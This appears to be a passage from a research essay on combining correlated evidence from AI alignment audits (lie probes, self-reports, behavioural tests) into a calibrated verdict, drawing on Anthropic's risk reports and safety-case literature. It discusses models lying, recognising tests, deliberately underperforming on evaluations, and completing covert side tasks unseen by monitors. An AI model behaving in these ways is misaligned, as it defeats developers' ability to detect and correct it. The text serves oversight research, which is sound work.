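| How the auditor calculates the evidence from two flags | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| True rates, allowing for the correlation | 26 |
| True rates, assuming independence | 144 |
| Hui and Walter's estimated rates, assuming independence | 630 |

The model has as many unknowns as observations, so the wrong estimates would fit the data perfectly and no check of fit could reveal the mistake.

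Using more methods helps less when their results are correlated. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests, two of which gave correlated results among ill people, and estimated the error rates as though all four were independent. This typically overestimated the correlated tests' true-positive rates by 9 percentage points, and in some cases by about 40. It also overestimated the other two tests' false-positive rates.

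The usual methods for finding the correlated tests were misleading. One common check identified the right pair in 12% of simulations and wrongly picked the two independent tests in 65%. The simulated correlations were strong, at 0.5 or 0.9, but the samples had 500 to 5,000 people, far more cases than an audit would have.

Rare hidden behaviours make the problem worse. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, estimate accuracy from the covariances between classifiers' results. If errors are independent and a share π of models are bad, two methods' flags have a covariance of

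π(1 − π)(t₁ − f₁)(t₂ − f₂)

In the running example, this is 0.0027 for the probe and the self-report at a base rate of 1%. A within-class correlation of 0.3 adds about 0.020, seven times as much. Most of the agreement would therefore come from shared errors, nearly all of them false alarms on clean models. The calculation might then divide the models into those that confess easily and those that don't, and label the first group bad.

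### Modelling the dependence

Newer methods try to account for shared errors. Many belong to weak supervision, a branch of machine learning that combines unreliable labels. *CARE* (2026) assumes that hidden factors, such as the length or formality of an answer, can influence all the judges at once, and tries to separate these factors from the answer's quality. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between pairs of judges. It argues that sorting judges into separate groups doesn't work well for language models, because they share training data, designs and prompts in overlapping ways.

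These methods address the right problem, but they need more data or stronger assumptions. Four yes/no methods applied to one population provide 15 observable quantities. If the methods' errors are independent, there are nine unknowns. Allowing a separate correlation for each of the six pairs, among both bad and clean models, adds 12 more, and the resulting 21 unknowns are more than the 15 quantities can determine. The auditor then has to assume something about the correlations, such as that one hidden factor causes all of them. The auditor also can't tell from the results alone whether that factor is a hidden behaviour or a dramatic style of writing.

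*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes using such estimates only as a warning. With four methods, an auditor can estimate the error rates from each group of three and compare the results. In the paper's experiments, error correlations were small when the estimates agreed and large when they didn't. An auditor could run this check on a large set of transcripts, but disagreement would show only that the independence assumption is wrong, not what the correct error rates are.

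Another option is to leave the question open until there is more evidence. *JABER* (2026), a system for checking labels, tracks two possible explanations when judges agree: the label is right, or the judges share a bias. It updates both as new judgements arrive. For an audit, useful new evidence would come from a method unlikely to share the suspected bias, such as a behavioural test that doesn't ask the model about itself.

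### Fitted weights or equal weights?

With so few labelled cases, fitted weights may be no better than equal ones. The closest evidence comes from panels of language models that judge text. Kohli compared several ways of combining nine judges on 1,000 items. On the main dataset, equal votes were right 72.0% of the time, and weights based on the judges' measured accuracy were right only slightly more often, at 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's procedure, which used no labels, was right 70.7% of the time. Weights based on the correlations between judges gave the largest improvement on one dataset but did worse than equal votes on another.

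In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) tested the effect of using fewer items. The figures below are averages over 30 random panels of five judges. They measure how well the combined scores matched the order of human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Test set | Items | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 50 | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.518 |
| News summaries | 200 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.547 |
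| Dialogue | 50 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.718 |
| Dialogue | 200 | 0.703 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Translation | 50 | 0.442 | 0.423 | 0.442 |
| Translation | 200 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.429 |

With 50 items, Dawid and Skene's procedure did worse than a plain average on all three test sets. On a five-point scale, it must estimate a table of 25 numbers for each judge. AGORA uses five numbers per judge and reduces the weight of judges whose scores seem uninformative. It never did worse than the plain average in these tests, but its gain was at most 0.008. Ahn found larger gains when some judges were much weaker than others. AGORA still assumes that judges' errors are independent once an item's quality is fixed, so two judges that share mistakes could get too much weight.

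A simple calculation shows why equal weights are hard to beat. Suppose two methods have independent errors, and bad models average 1 standard deviation above clean ones on both. With 13 organisms and 20 clean models, each measured separation has a standard error of about 0.36. The auditor could easily measure 0.7 for one method and 1.4 for the other, and give the second twice the weight. That would reduce the combined separation by about 5%, from 1.41 to 1.34. If one method really were twice as good, using equal weights would also reduce the separation by about 5%.

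Equal weights fail when a method is close to useless or gives inverted scores, as in the tests where adding a second score made a good one worse. They also give too much influence to methods that nearly duplicate each other. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' data, the activation oracle and the yes/no preference had almost the same pattern of successes, so it would make sense to average their scores first and count the result as one method.

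A few labelled cases may be enough for simpler decisions. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples per dataset to choose between a majority vote and more specialised rules. Their procedure selected the majority vote on all eight outside datasets. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a limited set of labels was usually more useful for calibrating a whole panel of judges than for narrowing the panel to its most accurate members.

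An auditor could apply both findings by dropping methods that fail on held-out families, grouping near-duplicates, and averaging the remaining standardised scores. The auditor would set the threshold using the clean models, and would then need the model organisms only to estimate how often bad models score above it, rather than to fit a separate weight for every method.

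## How should the combined evidence be stated as a verdict?

An audit leads to a decision, such as whether to release a model, investigate it further or retrain it. To make that decision, the developer needs the probability that the model has a hidden behaviour and some idea of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When to act

Let p be the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, F the cost of investigating a clean model, and M the cost of passing a bad one. If the developer investigates, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p)F. If it does not, the expected cost is pM. Investigating is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

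p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold for investigating is 1/51, or about 2%. The developer should therefore investigate many models that are probably clean. At a base rate of 1%, this threshold corresponds to the joint likelihood ratio of about 2 calculated earlier under the same assumption.

The formula assumes that an investigation always finds the behaviour. If investigations find only half of real hidden behaviours, they prevent only half of the harm, and the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 4%.

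More drastic actions need higher thresholds. Cancelling a release is a much greater loss than another week of tests. If a miss is only four times as bad as cancelling the release of a clean model, the threshold for cancelling is 1/5, or 20%. At an 8% probability of a hidden behaviour, the developer would then need to investigate further but would not yet have grounds to cancel the release, and a simple pass or fail would not show this difference.

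### The same evidence at different base rates

In the earlier example of four correlated scores, each two standard deviations above the clean average, the joint likelihood ratio was 8.5. If 1 model in 1,000 has a hidden behaviour, that evidence puts the probability that the audited model has one at about 0.8%. If 1 in 100 does, the probability is 8%, and if 1 in 10 does, it is 49%. A developer that investigates above 2% and cancels the release above 20% would take no action in the first case, investigate in the second and cancel in the third.

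Nobody knows the true base rate for highly capable models. The auditor can partly avoid this problem by working backwards from the threshold. With a likelihood ratio of 8.5, the probability exceeds 2% whenever the base rate is above about 0.23%, or 1 in 430. Two people who put the base rate at 1% and 5% can therefore agree that the model needs investigating.

The base rate also depends on what counts as a hidden behaviour. Many models may have some odd habit that they don't mention, but far fewer are likely to be sabotaging their developer's research. An auditor who uses a base rate for odd habits to calculate the probability of sabotage will greatly overestimate it.

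### Why a clean audit is weak evidence

Now suppose all four scores equal the clean average. Bad models average 1 standard deviation higher, so each score has a likelihood ratio of e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Multiplying the four ratios gives 0.14, which would cut the odds of a hidden behaviour to about a seventh. With a within-class correlation of 0.6, the correct ratio is e^(−2/2.8), or 0.49, so the odds only about halve.

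| Base rate | Probability after a clean audit | Probability if the auditor multiplies the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 1.5% |

The error matters most in the second row. If the threshold for further investigation is 2%, an auditor who multiplied the ratios would stop, although the correct probability is more than twice that threshold.

More scores of the same kind would hardly help. Even an unlimited number of them, all at the clean average, would have a joint ratio of 0.43. A single test that caught 95% of bad models and flagged 5% of clean ones would do much better, because a pass would have a ratio of 0.05.

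These ratios describe an average bad model, and a clean audit can be even weaker evidence about a particular behaviour. On the maths organism, for example, a denial that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe does not flag has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97, which is almost no evidence. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the behaviours the audit would probably have caught.

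### Two standards for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, which require very different levels of accuracy. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among many. A moderate signal is enough for this, even if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. The strong hope is that a detector will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a particular goal.

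There is a case for aiming at either. Developers ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, which favours the weak hope. But the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals in many settings to carry out a long plan without being caught. Evidence of such a goal could also be more informative than a single harmful action, which might be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat.

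Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is "well out of reach" for current methods but that the weak hope remains plausible. Their best single-layer detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on lies that GLM 5.1, an openly available model, was instructed to tell. If set to flag 1% of honest answers, it would have missed about 17% of those lies. The detectors did worse on models trained to lie.

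The evidence needed to reach 95% confidence that a model is clean depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 50%, the results need a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 or lower. At 10%, the threshold is 0.47, which the clean audit above narrowly misses. At 1%, confidence is already 99% before anyone runs a test. A developer could therefore report 95% confidence when nearly all of it comes from the assumed base rate.

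Cooney and colleagues also sketch how a developer might argue that a model has less than a 5% chance of believing it has a goal of escaping the developer's control. One team would build models that lie, and another would try to catch them lying. The developer would combine the detectors' miss rate with assumptions about how well the test matches reality to support a claim about the real model.

Two of those assumptions are especially doubtful. A model that recognises it is being tested might make its lies easier to catch than it would in deployment. The team building the lying models would also have far less computing power than a leading developer, so its models might be worse at hiding their lies. If either assumption is false, the tests could underestimate the miss rate of every detector, and agreement among the detectors would not reveal the error.

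### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers face a similar difficulty when they make claims about systems they cannot test exhaustively. They sometimes use a multi-legged argument, in which separate lines of evidence support one claim. For example, the safety case for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had two legs.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) shows why one line of argument may not be enough. Suppose a system handles 4,603 test demands without failing. If the tests represent real use, this supports 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the engineers are only 99% sure that the tests represent real use, their doubt about the claim could rise from 1% to 2%. Running more tests would reduce the doubt that comes from chance but not the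 doubt about the assumption.

In the same way, scoring more transcripts with a probe doesn't show whether it works on the kind of lie this model tells.

A second leg can help if it depends on a different assumption. Let a be the doubt that remains when a leg's assumption is true, and let r be the chance that both legs' assumptions are false. In one of the cases that Bloomfield and Littlewood analyse, the doubt after two supportive legs is at most

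a(1 − r) + r

In their example, a is 10% and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone gives 81% confidence.

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81% |

In the last row, the two assumptions are always false together, so the second leg adds no confidence. The formula is cautious because it treats two sound legs as no better than one, so confidence cannot exceed 90%. If the assumptions were independent and two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence would be 97.2%.

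Independence is hard to justify, however. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that engineers who discover that one assumption is false have reason to suspect that they misunderstand the system in other ways too.

A lie probe and a self-report both depend on the model recognising its own goal. If the main doubt about each method is whether the model does so, clean results from both are close to the case in the last row of the table. A behavioural test depends instead on the model behaving normally during testing.

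### When good news lowers confidence

An additional leg can even make a claim less believable. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an argument whose two legs are a formal verification that a program matches its specification and a long series of tests without a failure. Either the specification or the procedure for judging test outputs may be wrong, and engineers who get one wrong are more likely to get the other wrong.

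The two legs often work well together. In one example, each leaves 12% doubt by itself, and together they leave 4.5%. This is a real improvement, though much smaller than the 1.4% that an engineer would get by multiplying the two doubts. Another example gives a stranger result:

| Evidence | Confidence in the safety claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 99.96% |
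| Both | 96.7% |

Passing verification raises confidence when it is the only evidence, but adding it to the tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. In this example, less than 1% of programs would pass verification against a correct specification, while every program would pass against a wrong one. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the specification is wrong by more than 100. If the specification is wrong, the test procedure probably is too, so the 10,006 successful tests become weak evidence.

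Even a single leg can have this effect. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run of successes made it more likely that the test procedure was missing failures. In a different case, testing alone raised confidence from 59% to 71%, but testing after the program had passed verification raised it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

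Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether confidence would fall like this when real experts judge real systems. They note that some of the beliefs in their examples look unrealistic, such as near-certainty that the specification is correct. Their assumption that every program passes when checked against a wrong specification also strengthens the effect.

An audit result could still be suspiciously good for a similar reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model recognises the audit's tests. A model that recognises them always gets a spotless record, while one that doesn't gets one 10% of the time. After a spotless record, the chance that the model recognised the tests rises to 34%. The auditor would then have to give less weight to every other result that depends on the model not recognising a test.

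### How Anthropic's risk reports combine evidence

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its models will act against the company's intentions. It weighs the evidence largely through written arguments. The first report, a pilot, covered the state of risk in summer 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). In it, Anthropic gave general reasons for reassurance but did not consider them "sufficient on their own", so it also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one. An internal team and METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed the report. According to Anthropic, both agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

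Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats prior expectations and the alignment assessment as separate claims. This resembles the division between a base rate and a likelihood ratio. The prior expectations draw on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had producing subtly misaligned models on purpose.

The prior expectations and the assessment are not fully independent, though. A lack of warning signs from earlier models is reassuring only if those models could not have hidden a harmful goal, and the assessment of a new model relies on the same assumption about that model.

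Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released to a small group of customers. The report estimates separately whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It describes the sources of evidence for these estimates as "often independent".

At least one source of evidence supports both estimates. Anthropic tested whether the model could act covertly, for example by completing a secret side task while a monitor watched. In one set of tests, on transcripts with long written reasoning, the model succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The company took the low rate as evidence that the model could not hide a consistent harmful goal during the alignment assessment and that monitoring would catch most harmful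 actions.

Anthropic considered it unlikely that the model had deliberately done badly on these tests, but could not rule it out. If it had, both estimates would be too optimistic for the same reason, and multiplying them would understate the risk.

The report discusses dependence in several places. It says that evidence from the alignment assessment and from monitored use does not rely on misalignment having been visible during training. Because the model might recognise tests, Anthropic used data from real work inside the company. However, ordinary work is less varied than a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour.

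Researchers also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some misaligned behaviour, particularly going along with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This directly checks one common cause of failure, but its effectiveness depends on how well the researchers can identify those representations.

Anthropic also distinguishes a model that pursues a harmful goal consistently from one that misbehaves only in rare settings. It says audits provide less evidence about the second kind, so it relies more on internal use and monitoring for those models. A single overall probability would not show that difference.

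The report's verdict is that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The wording shows that the estimate rose, but not by how much. The probability could have risen from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 5%, and if the threshold were 2%, only the second increase would change the decision.

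Outside review provides a further check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but said that more analysis would improve parts of the report. METR worked from an unredacted report and other materials that Anthropic supplied. Such a review can catch faulty reasoning, but if it uses the developer's own test results, it may miss mistakes in how the developer produced them.

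### What a verdict should record

*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) argues that a proper risk assessment has to state confidence in a claim as a number. Researchers are still working on how to calculate such numbers. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method based on how an argument divides a claim into smaller ones.

A single number could make an AI audit look more precise than it is, because the error rates usually come from a few dozen model organisms at most. A range reflects this uncertainty better, provided the auditor shows what produces it. The example below records an invented audit with the four correlated scores.

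| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | This version of the model has a hidden behaviour that could cause serious harm |
| Results | Probe, prefilling, readout and self-report each score 2 standard deviations above the average of 60 clean models; the auditor ran no other tests |
| Shared causes | The probe and readout used the same transcripts; one judge model scored the prefilled answers and self-reports |
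| Base rate | 1%, with 0.1% and 10% as alternatives |
| Range | 0.5% to 72%, with a central estimate of 8% |
| Decision | Investigate, but do not cancel the release yet |
| Next test | Compare the model's behaviour across settings without asking it about itself |

The claim should name the model version and the settings the auditor tested, since a model may have a hidden goal in only some settings, as the cloud-provider organism does. The results should include tests that found nothing.

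The entry for shared causes lets a reader judge how much the methods' agreement is worth. It should cover shared assumptions, such as the model's awareness of its own goal, as well as shared prompts, transcripts, judges and training data. If nobody has measured the correlations, the auditor can calculate the result for several plausible values:

| Within-class correlation | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
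|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 19% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 0.8% | 8% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 5% | 36% |

The range is very wide, but it still supports a decision. The probability is above the 2% threshold for investigating in seven of the nine cases, including every case with a base rate of 1% or more. It is above the 20% threshold for cancelling the release in every case with a base rate of 10%, whatever the correlation, and in no other case. An argument about whether to cancel should therefore focus on the base rate, because a better estimate of the correlation is unlikely to settle it.

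The best follow-up test is the one whose result would differ most between the competing explanations. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an 8% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour and a 92% chance that it only confesses too easily. A new self-report prompt might get a confession 70% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. A confession would then raise the probability of a hidden behaviour to 9%, a denial would lower it to 6%, and the decision would stay the same either way.

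A behavioural test might instead flag 80% of models with a hidden behaviour and 5% of clean models that confess easily. A flag would then raise the probability to 58%, high enough to cancel the release, and no flag would lower it to 1.8%, just below the threshold for investigating further. As with the second test in a cascade, the 5% must be the rate among clean models that raised the same earlier flags.
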